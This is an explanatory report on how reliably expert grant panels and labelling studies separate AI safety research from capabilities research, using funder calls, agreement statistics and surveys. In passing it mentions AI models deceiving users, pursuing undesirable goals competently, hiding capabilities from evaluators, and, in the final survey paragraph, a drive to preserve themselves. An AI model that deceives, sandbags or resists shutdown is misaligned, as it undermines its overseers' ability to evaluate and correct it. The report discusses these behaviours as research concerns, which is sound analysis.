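# How reliably expert panels can tell AI safety research from capabilities research

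## What the panel has to decide and how its errors are counted

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Capabilities research makes AI systems better at tasks in general. Governments, charities and AI companies fund safety research through grant programmes, and many of them choose projects by having a panel of experts read and score the proposals, as science funders have done for decades. A project meant to make AI safer can also make it more powerful, and a funder who worries about powerful AI does not want to pay for that by accident. The reviewers therefore also have to judge, from a short document and before anyone has done the work, whether a project is safety research or capabilities research.

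There appears to be no published study in which independent panels sorted the same AI proposals into safety and capabilities, so the evidence on how reliably they do it is indirect. It comes from surveys of AI experts, results on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), and many studies of grant and conference review in other sciences. To interpret this evidence, readers need to know how panels work, what their verdicts are about, and a few terms for the ways a verdict can be wrong.

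### How a panel reaches a verdict

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, runs one of the best documented panel systems. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes how it works. At least three members of a review group each write a critique of a proposal and give it a preliminary score for its likely overall impact, from 1 (best) to 9. The group generally discusses only the half of its proposals with the best average preliminary scores. After the discussion, every member scores the proposal, including those who wrote no critique, and the final score is their average.

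The groups now discuss even fewer applications. A lapse in government funding in 2025 left a backlog of missed meetings, so NIH changed its procedures. With more than 35,000 applications under review for January 2027, NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) keeps the discussed share at 30–35% in most meetings. The middle third is not discussed but can still be funded.

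This early cut depends on very few people. If one of three reviewers is a point too harsh, the average score moves by a third of a point. The same error by one of twenty voting members would move it by only a twentieth of a point, but those members don't score proposals that were cut at the preliminary stage.

The funding line, set after scoring, is the point on the ranked list where the money runs out. At the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, three "introducers" lead the discussion of each proposal. The panel then ranks all the proposals and, according to EPSRC's *Role of panel meetings in peer review*, marks the point below which it thinks funding would be inappropriate. EPSRC's *What happens after you submit your proposal* explains that a programme manager works out how far down the list the budget reaches. A proposal the panel considers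 fundable can therefore still be turned down because the budget doesn't reach it.

About half of NIH's institutes used to set a similar cutoff, called the "payline". NIH (2025) told them to stop relying on it from the January 2026 round and to weigh the written critiques together with factors such as health priorities, career stage and geographic balance. In August 2026, NIH proposed hiding the final score from everyone who decides on the award. They would see only whether a proposal fell in the top quarter, in the next quarter, or among those not discussed. One of NIH's reasons was that scores are estimates with "imperfect discriminative ability". However, a proposal just outside the top quarter may still be no worse than one just inside it.

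Funders of AI safety work use a similar process. *Strengthening AI Resilience*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes one grant programme for protecting society and critical infrastructure from AI-related risks. More than 150 external reviewers narrowed over 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those for merit and potential impact, and the institute chose the final 20. Fewer than 7% of applications won a grant, so small differences in judgment near the cutoff had a considerable effect on which projects were funded.

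The same institute leads the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems reliably act as people intend. Government, industry and philanthropic funders back it jointly. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, shortlisted applicants spend about four weeks improving their proposals with an expert sponsor, and then a panel independent of the sponsors assesses the proposals. Each funder may also score applications by its own criteria, so one proposal can be judged against several definitions of a good project. None of the five published first-stage criteria covers capability side effects, meaning capability progress that results from a project done for safety.

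The scoring scale also affects whether reviewers can record that a project would do more harm than good. Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund that supports AI safety projects among others, can do this because they score each grant from −5 to +5, where 0 means zero impact. One of them described the scale in the forum thread *Do the LTFF fund managers make forecasts about potential outcomes of grants?* Reviewers using NIH's 1 to 9 scale can only record that a project would do little good.

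### Topic, intent and effect

Reviewers can interpret "Is this safety research?" as a question about the proposal's topic, its authors' intentions, or the effect the work will have.

Topic is the easiest to judge, because the proposal states it. A proposal to study how a neural network represents information internally, or to catch a model deceiving its users, falls in a recognised area of safety research. Two reviewers using the same list of areas should mostly agree. Some proposals will fit neither label, since much machine learning research improves performance in one narrow domain, such as reading medical scans, and hardly bears on safety or general capability.

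Intent is a harder criterion to use, though there is a case for asking about it. Researchers are often open about their motives, and someone who spends the day thinking about how a system might go wrong will probably choose different experiments from someone who wants a better product. But applicants know what the funder hopes to hear, and if a panel rewards stated motives, more applicants will claim to have them. The panel may also turn away a researcher who is curious about neural networks and whose findings would have been more useful than a committed applicant's. Well-intentioned work can also have large side effects. For example, a team could sincerely propose to train a model more powerful than any that now exists to study its safety.

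Only effect corresponds to what the funder wants to buy, which is a project's differential safety value: the safety progress it adds, minus the harm from the capability progress it adds, both compared with what would have happened without it. No reviewer can observe this value when the funder decides on the grant. It stays partly hidden afterwards because no one can observe what would have happened if the funder had said no. For example, if another group would have published the same method six months later, the project brought everything that followed from the method, good and bad, forward by six months.

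*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives examples of research whose effect differs from its topic. Some researchers treat teaching a model its users' preferences as a safety goal. But users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences over a broad range of tasks can amount to making the model more capable. Work on truthfulness has the same problem. A model can become more truthful by becoming more honest or better calibrated (more accurate about its own uncertainty), but also by getting more answers right, which is a capability improvement. Conversely, pretraining, the broad initial training that makes models more accurate, also improves several measures of robustness and monitoring that safety researchers care about.

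A panel can thus agree almost perfectly about the topic of research and still be wrong about its effect. This makes studies of expert agreement easy to misread, so readers should check which of the three questions the experts were answering before being reassured by a high agreement figure.

### Why reviewers can agree on the facts and not on the verdict

The case for distinguishing safety progress from capabilities progress goes back to Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom argued that people get around bans on lucrative technologies, so those who want to reduce danger should try to change the order in which technologies arrive, slowing the hazardous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. He called this policy differential technological development.

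Applied to a single grant, the idea fits in one line. The formula is an illustration, not a rule that these funders apply:

V = B − λC

A project's differential safety value is V = B − λC, where B is the safety progress it adds, C is the capability progress it adds, and λ (lambda) is the harm a reviewer assigns to each unit of C. If B = 2 and C = 5, a reviewer who sets λ at 0.2 gets V = 2 − 1 = +1 and should want to fund the project, while one who sets λ at 0.6 gets V = 2 − 3 = −1 and should want to stop it. Both accept the same forecast of what the project will achieve, but they disagree about funding it because their values of λ are on opposite sides of the break-even value, B/C = 0.4.

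Disagreement about λ matters because it includes most of what divides people about AI. The section of *Existential Risks* that introduced differential technological development also listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it would help with other dangers and humanity would have to face its risks eventually anyway. A reviewer who still held that view would set λ near zero, or even below it. Other people would set λ high because they expect the safety problem to take many years of sequential work, which makes each year lost to faster capability progress very harmful. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the effect of greater capability on safety "mixed", which in these terms means uncertainty even about whether λ is positive or negative.

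They propose that researchers improve the *ratio* of safety to capabilities. The ratio B/C and the difference V give the same answer on whether a project is worth doing, since V is positive exactly when B/C exceeds λ (taking C and λ as positive), but they can rank projects differently. If λ is 0.2, the project above has a ratio of 0.4 and a V of 1, while a tiny project with B = 0.2 and C = 0.1 has a ratio of 2 but a V of only 0.18. A panel that ranks by ratio will favour small projects with high ratios over large ones with higher V, which may or may not be what the funder wants.

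Hendrycks and Mazeika also give the more cautious advice to keep the effect on general capabilities close to zero. This is especially useful for panels because when C is near zero, λ hardly matters, and reviewers with opposite views about AI can reach the same verdict. To check for it, they recommend measuring a new method twice, once on the safety goal and once on something that tracks general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. That is sound advice for a finished method, but a proposal has no method to run yet, so the reviewers must forecast both numbers.

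C is even harder to estimate because it depends on what would have happened without the project. Some researchers say they must advance capabilities in order to study safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that capabilities work is not neglected and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to do it. This seems right as an argument against advancing capabilities on purpose. But if the rest of the field would soon make the same advance anyway, any one grant may add little capability progress, and a reviewer who attributes the whole advance to the project overstates C.

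This formula can mislead because B and C are both forecasts, and their averages can hide a small chance of a large effect. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of adding nothing to capabilities and a 10% chance of adding 50. Its expected C is 5, but a reviewer who pictures the most likely outcome will write down zero. The formula also treats every unit of safety progress as equally valuable. Some alignment researchers distinguish work that many people can divide among themselves from work that must be done in sequence, with one generation of ideas finished before the next can start. If sequential work is the scarcer kind, a project can produce plenty of divisible work, bring dangerous systems two years nearer, and do more harm than good even with B well above C.

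### Counting the errors

Reliability is how consistently independent reviewers or panels give the same proposal the same verdict. Validity is how well the verdicts match what they are supposed to detect. A panel that approved every proposal with "alignment" in the title and rejected the rest would have perfect reliability but very little validity.

Noise is unwanted scatter among judgments of the same proposal, and bias is error that runs in one direction. Averaging the scores of more independent reviewers reduces noise but not bias. Suppose a project's true V is −1, but its authors describe it so attractively that reviewers give it +0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Averaging four reviewers' scores reduces the scatter to 1, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.2. The bias remains 1.5 in both cases, so the larger panel is more confident in a score that still has the wrong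 sign.

That calculation depends heavily on independent judgments. Once panel members have heard each other argue, their scores tend to converge whether or not the argument was good, so close agreement after discussion does not show that a panel is reliable. Showing that requires a second panel to judge the same proposals without knowing what the first one decided. Differences over λ also count as noise, even though no reviewer has made a mistake, because the reason another panel would have said yes makes no difference to the applicant.

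Raw agreement is a poor measure of reliability when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two reviewers label 100 proposals as follows.

| | Reviewer B: safety | Reviewer B: capabilities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: safety | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Reviewer A: capabilities | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

They agree on 84 of the 100, which sounds good. But each of them says "safety" 88% of the time, so they would often agree even if they had labelled at random at those rates. Both would say "safety" in 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.4% of cases and both "capabilities" in 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4%, which makes 79% agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

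kappa = (0.84 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79) ≈ 0.24

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so these reviewers are much closer to chance than 84% suggests. The weak agreement shows in the capabilities column, where reviewer B flags only 4 of the 12 proposals that reviewer A flags. Kappa also needs careful interpretation because it depends on the mix of verdicts. If the reviewers had agreed on 42 safety and 42 capabilities proposals and split on the same 16, raw agreement would still be 84%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68.

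The usual measure of agreement for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between proposals rather than between reviewers of the same proposal. At 0.25, a quarter of the variance in individual scores comes from the proposals, and the rest comes from who reviewed them and other noise.

Kappa and the intraclass correlation measure agreement among reviewers, so neither can reveal a mistake that all the reviewers share. Sensitivity and specificity compare the panel's verdicts with the truth. Sensitivity is the share of capabilities proposals that the panel flags, and specificity is the share of safety proposals that it passes. If 10 proposals in 100 are capabilities work and the panel flags 7 of them, along with 9 of the 90 safety proposals, its sensitivity is 70% and its specificity is 90%. A stricter panel can have higher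 sensitivity but lower specificity, and a panel that flagged every proposal would have 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity. How far a funder should trust a flag also depends on the base rate, which is the share of capabilities proposals in the pool.

Calculating either figure requires knowing the correct answer for each proposal. A careful group of experts could supply those answers if the panel is classifying proposals by topic. If the panel is judging their effect, no correct answers are available when it meets. Later answers are only estimates, because each depends on a guess about what the field would have done without the grant.

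## Written rules for drawing the line

Funders can give reviewers a written rule for separating AI safety research from capabilities research. Calls for proposals list the kinds of work a funder will consider and the criteria its reviewers will use. Several recent calls for AI safety research also include a sentence or two meant to exclude capabilities research. These sentences differ enough that one funder might reject a proposal as out of scope while another ranks it near the top.

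An invented proposal helps to compare them. A university team works on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Its agents buy supplies for different companies in a simulated market, and they sometimes pay the wrong supplier or trigger a series of duplicate orders. The team wants to train the model behind the agents to reread its plan before each action and stop if something looks wrong. In a pilot, costly errors fell by 40%, and the share of purchases completed correctly rose from 60% to 72%. The researchers want safer agents, but their method would work for almost any task, and agents that catch their own mistakes can take on longer and harder jobs.

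### Excluding better performance

*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call run by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, two philanthropic partners, offered $20 million over two years for research on the safety of systems that learn from data. NSF managed the review and made the decisions, while its partners only observed.

The call excluded proposals that increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of improving standard performance measures, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. This rule concerns a project's effects, and specifically requires reviewers to decide where the safety gain comes from. The self-checking proposal's pilot results don't settle that. The agents may make fewer costly errors because they are better at purchasing in general, which would put the project out of scope. Or rereading may be especially good at catching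 payments that no one can reverse, which would keep the project in scope. The team could find out by comparing its agents with others that reach 72% by a different route, such as a larger model. If those agents make just as few costly errors, the safety gain comes from general performance. But this comparison is itself a research project, and applicants had only 15 pages to describe all their planned work.

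Some supporters of AI safety took this sentence to exclude any research with large capability side effects. One objection was that it excludes only work whose whole safety benefit comes from making a system more competent on standard measures. Work that improved a model's situational awareness (its knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in) might still be eligible. So might a tool for understanding models that turned out to be more useful for building them than for making them safe.

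The objection seems right. In terms of V = B − λC, the NSF sentence excludes projects whose safety progress B comes from their capability progress C. It sets no limit on C when B has another source. A project could comply even if its findings about the inner workings of models produced 2 units of safety progress and 20 of capability progress.

The exclusion is also missing from the criteria that NSF asked reviewers to apply, so once a proposal was accepted as in scope, nothing in them would have prompted a panel to consider whether it might advance capabilities. Reviewers were given NSF's two standard criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts, and four specific to this call, which covered the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and the plan for validating it. NSF's examples of broader impacts include greater US economic competitiveness, so a reviewer could count a capability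 side effect in a project's favour.

A more recent call, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, has a stricter rule. It invited proposals until August 2026 for research on the risks that arise when many agents with different owners interact. Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) jointly fund the call, which offers grants of up to $1 million.

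The "capability advancement" entry in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* contains two tests. The first concerns intent. Work that aims mainly to make agents more capable, including better at cooperating in general, is out of scope if it has no clear safety motivation. The second concerns what the project will produce, which is closer to effect. A project is excluded "regardless of framing" if it mainly delivers a better-performing system and treats safety as secondary.

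The self-checking proposal passes the test of intent. To apply the other test, reviewers must decide whether its main contribution is the 40% fall in costly errors or the 12-point rise in completed purchases. Both come from the same training, and the team can open its abstract with either. "Regardless of framing" means that reviewers shouldn't rely on the abstract, but the rule doesn't specify what to use instead. They could look at the planned experiments. A team that plans to spend most of its budget on raising completion rates is probably building a better purchasing agent.

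This rule would exclude some well-intentioned capabilities work that a test of motive would allow. But it applies only to a project's main contribution, so it doesn't cover by-products. Suppose a project's main product is a tool for monitoring groups of agents, and the team also releases the thousands of realistic tasks it used to test the tool. The project would still be in scope, even though AI companies might find those tasks very useful for training more capable agents.

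### Asking what companies will do anyway

Some rules exclude work that will soon be unnecessary or that someone else will do. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, used this approach in its *TAIS RFP* (2025), published under its former name, Open Philanthropy. The call describes 21 areas of technical AI safety research, including one on inputs that lead a model to break its developer's rules, whether or not the user intends it.

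Proposals in this area should study "competent" violations, in which a model pursues an undesirable goal effectively over several steps or in varied situations. Cases where the model merely misunderstands, makes a mistake or invents facts don't qualify, because Open Philanthropy expects incompetent failures to disappear as developers make their models more capable.

The rule is therefore about how much lasting safety progress a project adds compared with what would have happened without it. It should also exclude a good deal of capabilities research, since much of that corrects incompetence. Paying the wrong supplier is a mistake, so the self-checking proposal fails. However, the team could apply to the same funder under a neighbouring area, on improving a model's worst behaviour. A focus on competent violations is only a preference there, so the proposal could be less attractive but still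 eligible.

The rule also depends on a forecast that may not hold everywhere. As agents improve, people will give them more to do. If the rate of serious mistakes per action halves while the number of actions triples, total serious mistakes rise by 50%. Research on preventing mistakes could then remain valuable for safety for some time, even though each new model is more competent than the last.

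Open Philanthropy was more relaxed about capability gains in other parts of the 2025 call. It suggested using "white-box" methods, which draw on a model's internal workings, to bring out the model's full abilities when testing whether it is dangerous. One example was removing noise from the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). Open Philanthropy added that strong versions of these methods could amount to "post-training capability augmentation", but attached no warning. There is a good safety reason for this work, because a test that underestimates a model's abilities could lead a company to release a dangerous model. But a method that reliably brings out hidden abilities would also help a company improve its product.

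Another area is building small models that do more of their reasoning in readable text, where people can monitor it. Proposals had to go further than companies already have reason to go, and to widen the gap between a model's performance with written reasoning and without it. A team could meet the second requirement by making the model either worse at silent reasoning or better at written reasoning, though only the latter adds to capabilities.

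When the call asks researchers to measure general capability, the aim is mostly to check whether a safety method weakens the model too much. Under the call, new tests of rule-breaking should ideally also record any "degradation of general model capabilities". This makes sense because companies are unlikely to adopt a safety method that ruins their product. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended a similar measurement to catch unwanted gains in capability. The same experiment could serve both purposes, but reviewers would need to know that a rise in capability can count against a project.

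The multi-agent call has a related criterion, "philanthropic fit". Reviewers consider whether commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem because of a market failure, or a failure of coordination or incentives. The self-checking proposal would probably do badly on this criterion, because every company that sells purchasing agents wants them to stop paying the wrong supplier.

This is a sensible way to avoid wasting charitable money, but it gives less protection against capability side effects than it seems to. If companies would have developed the same training method within a few months, the grant adds little to either safety or capabilities. A project is more worrying if it discovers something useful to companies that they would not have found for years. Basic research of that kind is a standard example of market failure, because whoever pays for it captures only a small part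 of the benefit, so a reviewer could give it a high mark for philanthropic fit. The Cooperative AI Foundation also welcomes foundational work that may have later applications beyond the project's charitable purpose.

For three of its 21 areas, Open Philanthropy warned that it "may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". The areas were model designs that are easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. The warning was about telling useful work from off-target work, rather than safety from capabilities. Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for these areas and encouraged applicants to choose another if they could. A higher bar reduces the number of bad grants, but if reviewers can't tell good proposals from bad ones in these areas, it will turn away both at about the same rate.

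### Weighing acceleration once for a whole programme

Coefficient Giving considered side effects on AI capabilities most directly in *AI for Forecasting and Sound Reasoning*, a funding call for AI systems that make forecasts or help people reason well. The call closed in February 2026, and Coefficient Giving planned to award around $8–10 million in total. It acknowledged that the projects might "inadvertently accelerate AI capabilities" by generating useful training data or encouraging developers to compete on benchmarks.

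The funder still judged that the net effect was more likely to be positive. The sums were fairly modest, and the projects would mostly apply models to particular tasks rather than fundamentally improve the models. The resulting tools might also make models more transparent and better calibrated. The funder also defined the scope to avoid encouraging abilities with "agentic or deceptive potential".

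This judgment about effect considers both sides of the formula, which is more than the other calls offer, but Coefficient Giving made it for the programme as a whole. It assessed individual proposals mainly on how likely they were to succeed and how much they could improve high-stakes decisions. A programme can be worthwhile overall and still contain a grant that does serious harm. Suppose 19 grants each have a V of +1 and one has a V of −10. The total is +9, which supports the funder's judgment, but it would be +19 without the harmful grant. To find that grant, someone has to check each proposal.

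The self-checking proposal would probably be out of scope here, because it would produce a better agent. But if the team replaced purchasing with fact-checking, so that the model reread its claims and flagged the doubtful ones, the project would match the funder's interest in models that can identify their own limitations. The training method and its value to a company building agents would be almost the same, so in practice the scope restriction depends largely on a project's topic.

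### Criteria that don't mention capabilities

The UK's Alignment Project has no rule of this kind. *How to apply*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the project's five criteria: whether the proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver with the resources it requests. Relevance depends on topic, since the research must fit the programme's objectives and preferably one of its priority areas.

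The criteria come closest to addressing side effects under feasibility, which mentions considering "potential risks and mitigation strategies". Because this phrase follows a requirement that the research be technically and logistically feasible, most reviewers would probably take it to mean risks to the project, such as delays. A reviewer could perhaps raise a capability side effect here, but a colleague who gave the same proposal full marks for feasibility would not be misreading the criterion.

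The self-checking proposal might do well. It has a clear plan, pilot data and a practical output, and AISI asks applicants to consider how their research fits the needs of industry or regulators. Its weak point is relevance, because the programme is about misaligned AI rather than error-prone AI. But AISI encourages applicants who are unsure about scope to apply.

The application form has no question about side effects either. According to the AI Security Institute, first-stage applicants have 500 words to explain the problem and their solution, 500 for the deliverables and timeline, and 200 for the budget. A reviewer has to infer C from a short text about why the project would be good. One added question, such as "Who else would use this method, and for what?", would give reviewers some information about side effects.

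Schmidt Sciences and ARIA support both the Alignment Project and the multi-agent call, which excludes better-performing systems and commercial products. The Alignment Project offers some recipients venture capital to speed up commercial alignment products. The two programmes have different aims, so supporting both isn't necessarily inconsistent. But you can tell little from a funder's participation in a call about how its reviewers will treat capability side effects. Some funders in the Alignment Project may well consider those side effects under their own criteria.

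### The complaint that funders lack scoring rubrics

A scoring rubric lists criteria, the points each is worth, and what a proposal must do to earn them. In 2025 a rejected applicant complained that the major charitable funders of AI safety had no rubrics and relied on their staff's impressions. Rejection letters contained no scores. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) scored proposals from −5 to +5, but nothing specified what earned a 2 rather than a 3. The complaint was mainly about grants for AI policy and advocacy, but the LTFF scores technical research on the same scale.

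Several grantmakers responded. One LTFF manager doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, and said that the LTFF deliberately included people with different principles. Another had concluded that cost-effectiveness was so hard to estimate well that funders mostly had to make qualitative best guesses. A third feared that applicants would pursue the points rather than the purpose behind them. The applicant replied to the third grantmaker that reviewers could overrule the points as long as they explained why.

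NSF and the Alignment Project both publish criteria, though without points for each, and some public funders of social services do use points, so the claim that no functional fund has formal criteria is too strong. The argument for managers having different principles is better, since a fund whose managers all had the same view of AI could make the same mistake in every grant. But a single overall score hides those differences. If two managers both give a project +1, one may expect no capability side effect, while the other expects a large one and thinks it harmless. A rubric with separate entries for B, C and λ would show where they disagree.

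Gaming the rules is a serious worry because applicants can easily write that their work will have little effect on capabilities. Funders could reduce the problem by asking for evidence, such as a pilot's results on a general benchmark. Structured scoring might also make judgments more consistent, but even very consistent scores could miss capability side effects if the rubric has no line for them.

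### Rules for labelling published papers

Researchers who measure the size of the AI safety field also need a rule for what counts as safety research. Their job is easier than grant reviewers' in one respect, because the work they classify already exists.

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines AI safety research as research focused on making sure that AI systems do their intended jobs in real-world conditions with minimal adverse side effects. Safety must be the main subject, so a short impact assessment at the end of an unrelated article isn't enough. Articles about making AI more accurate or efficient in general usually don't count, even though accuracy has some bearing on safety. Articles that present benchmark gains as their main selling point are less likely to count. Annotators should leave out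 articles whose relevance is unclear.

These instructions are more detailed than anything in the funding calls, but they address only a paper's topic. The "side effects" in the definition are those of a deployed AI system, such as a car that injures someone, and don't include consequences of the research itself, such as faster progress in capabilities. The self-checking paper would probably count as safety research if it were mainly about preventing bad purchases, but probably not if it were mainly about the rise from 60% to 72%.

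CSET staff tested the definition by labelling articles over several rounds. ETO then wrote simple automatic rules to reproduce those labels, based on keywords and other clues such as the year of publication. It kept only rules with a precision of at least 74%, meaning that staff had also labelled as safety research at least 74% of the articles a rule picked out as such. ETO used these rules to label a much larger set of articles, then trained its final classifier on that set.

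The 74% figure is a minimum for each rule, not the accuracy of the final classifier. ETO's explanation doesn't include that accuracy, or how often two staff members gave the same article the same label. Without that rate of agreement, it is hard to know how good a classifier could be, because no classifier can consistently match people who disagree with one another. ETO describes its counts as estimates and says there is room for reasonable disagreement about the definition.

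*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, another labelling exercise, published in 2026, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026, including two of the three 2026 conferences. The model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety, meaning risks from advanced or misaligned AI; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

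Two careful sets of rules can disagree about many papers. ETO counts research on bias and explainability as safety, while the conference study puts much of it in other classes. Panels using the two definitions would reach different verdicts, even if every reviewer followed the instructions perfectly.

The conference study also assigns each paper to only one class, so a paper can't be both safety and capabilities. Its second-largest safety category, alignment training, has 457 papers and probably includes work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's preferences. Experts disagree about how to classify that work. If the model labels such a paper as safety, the data don't record any side effect on capabilities.

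Because safety papers are rare in this pool, even a small error rate can noticeably change the count. If the model wrongly labelled 2% of the other papers as safety, that would add about 1,070 papers, nearly half of the reported total. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives no error rate, but it publishes the model's reasoning for every paper so others can check it. It calls the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes "inherently fuzzy".

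Its authors also considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. That would have been closer to a question about effect. They left it out because they found language models poor at it, and noted that human judgments were sometimes contradictory too, though they didn't measure either weakness. These were finished papers, and a panel would have to make a similar judgment from a plan.

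The study also shows why affiliation is a poor guide to intent. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to a safety organisation or funder on the authors' list. In 2026, only 150 of 954 (16%) did. A reviewer who trusted only familiar names would now doubt most safety papers.

### Depending on capabilities and adding to them

Another 2026 study, *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, examined 521 papers and blog posts on AI safety, nearly all from 2019 to 2025. It assessed how much each one's central result depended on frontier models, the most capable models of the time, rather than whether the work had capability side effects. A language model scored 477 of the 521 from 1 to 4 and found too little evidence to score the rest.

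| Score | What the central result needed | Works | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI model | 59 | 12.4% |
| 2 | Only smaller, older or specialised models | 248 | 52.0% |
| 3 | No frontier model, though stronger models made the work substantially better | 157 | 32.9% |
| 4 | A frontier model | 13 | 2.7% |

These scores describe the capabilities that safety research uses, not the capabilities it adds as a side effect. A team could score 2 for developing a training method on a small, old model, and AI companies could then use the method to make their newest models more capable. Another team could score 4 because it needs the newest model to study how that model deceives people, without making any model more capable. If the self-checking team ran its pilot on an old model, its project would score 2, but that score wouldn't help a reviewer estimate C.

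The study is more relevant to the argument that researchers must advance capabilities in order to study safety. If that were generally true, many more than 13 works should have needed a frontier model. Even among the most cited quarter, the share was only 7.3%. However, the sample leaves out unpublished work inside AI companies, where dependence on frontier models is probably greatest. Many of the "older" models were at or near the frontier a few years earlier, so the research still relied on past progress in capabilities. Even so, a project that needs a frontier model can usually study one that a company has already built.

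*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* also gives a rare figure for how often a machine and a person agree when they apply the same written rule. Its author scored ten works by hand and matched the model on five. All five disagreements were about whether a work deserved a 2 or a 3. The model gave a 3 whenever a stronger model had measurably improved the results, while the author gave a 2 if a weaker model had already been enough to establish the main claim. The disagreements came from different interpretations of the word "materially" in the rubric. The word "primarily" in the NSF and multi-agent calls leaves reviewers similar room to disagree. Ten works are too few to measure agreement precisely, since five matches out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%.

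## How far AI experts agree with one another

No one appears to have directly tested agreement by having several experts independently sort the same finished papers or proposals into safety and capabilities. Such a test wouldn't be hard to run. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) describes a design that would work. Twelve experts each read 330 scientific papers and judged whether each was an AI paper, so that three people independently labelled each of the 1,320 papers. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, and then treated the majority's label as correct. A funder could do the same with old proposals, though the majority's label would be more reliable for a proposal's topic than for its effect.

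The closest existing substitute for a study of expert agreement is *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which used language models instead of experts to label 69,290 conference papers as AI safety, AI ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. It classified work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety, and work on the robustness of narrower models as reliability. Two models applying the same definition agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.85.

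Agreement was much lower between studies that used different definitions. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller (2025) classed as safety in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, only 27.3%, about 514, counted as safety under Silva and Oduro's definition. Roytburg and Miller had searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, and scored the rest by the share of their matching keywords that came from the safety list. Their method has no separate class for reliability, so a paper on a robust image classifier could easily be classed as safety.

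This is fairly good news for funders, who can write a definition more easily than they can change reviewers' minds. But two language models trained on similar data may share the same biases, so their kappa probably overstates how well two people would agree. The models were also judging topic, which is the easy part of the task.

### Surveys of research areas and beliefs

Surveys of specialists come closer to a real panel, at least in who answers the questions. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 people, mainly researchers who had written key publications in those areas, and 53 took part. Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement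 was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million more over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

The 546 assessments average 5.2 per area but are spread very unevenly. Sixteen people rated the most popular area, detecting hidden capabilities, while 29 areas had too few ratings to analyse. The top-ranked area, forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow, averaged the maximum 5 for importance from three people and 4.25 for tractability from four. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying the two averages, which gave this one 21.25. If one of the three had given it a 3 for importance, it would have scored 18.4 and come sixth.

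Respondents agreed most about evaluation, monitoring and detection. They disagreed most about how to implement safety mechanisms, and several hardware and infrastructure topics were among the most divisive. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because an area with a very high average rating can't have much disagreement. Three ratings that average 4.67 can only be 5, 5 and 4, but three that average 3 could be 3, 3 and 3 or 1, 3 and 5. The choice of respondents probably also raised agreement, because people who publish on a topic tend to think it matters. Responses were anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether respondents were favouring their own fields.

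The two statements, on importance and tractability, both concern B, the safety progress in V = B − λC, and neither covers side effects, C. One respondent did raise C, commenting that advances in dual-use capabilities could offset the safety benefits of the top-ranked area. This person wanted future support to go to independent and academic researchers, but a rating of the whole area can't express a judgment about who should get a grant. The survey suggests that specialists might agree on which topics deserve a call for proposals, but it gives little evidence about whether they would agree on the proposals submitted.

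Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts for their beliefs about AI risk. These beliefs have more to do with λ, the harm a reviewer assigns to each unit of capability progress. The experts' opinions formed two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that people overstate catastrophic risks and can always switch off a system that behaves badly. They also wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and favoured more caution.

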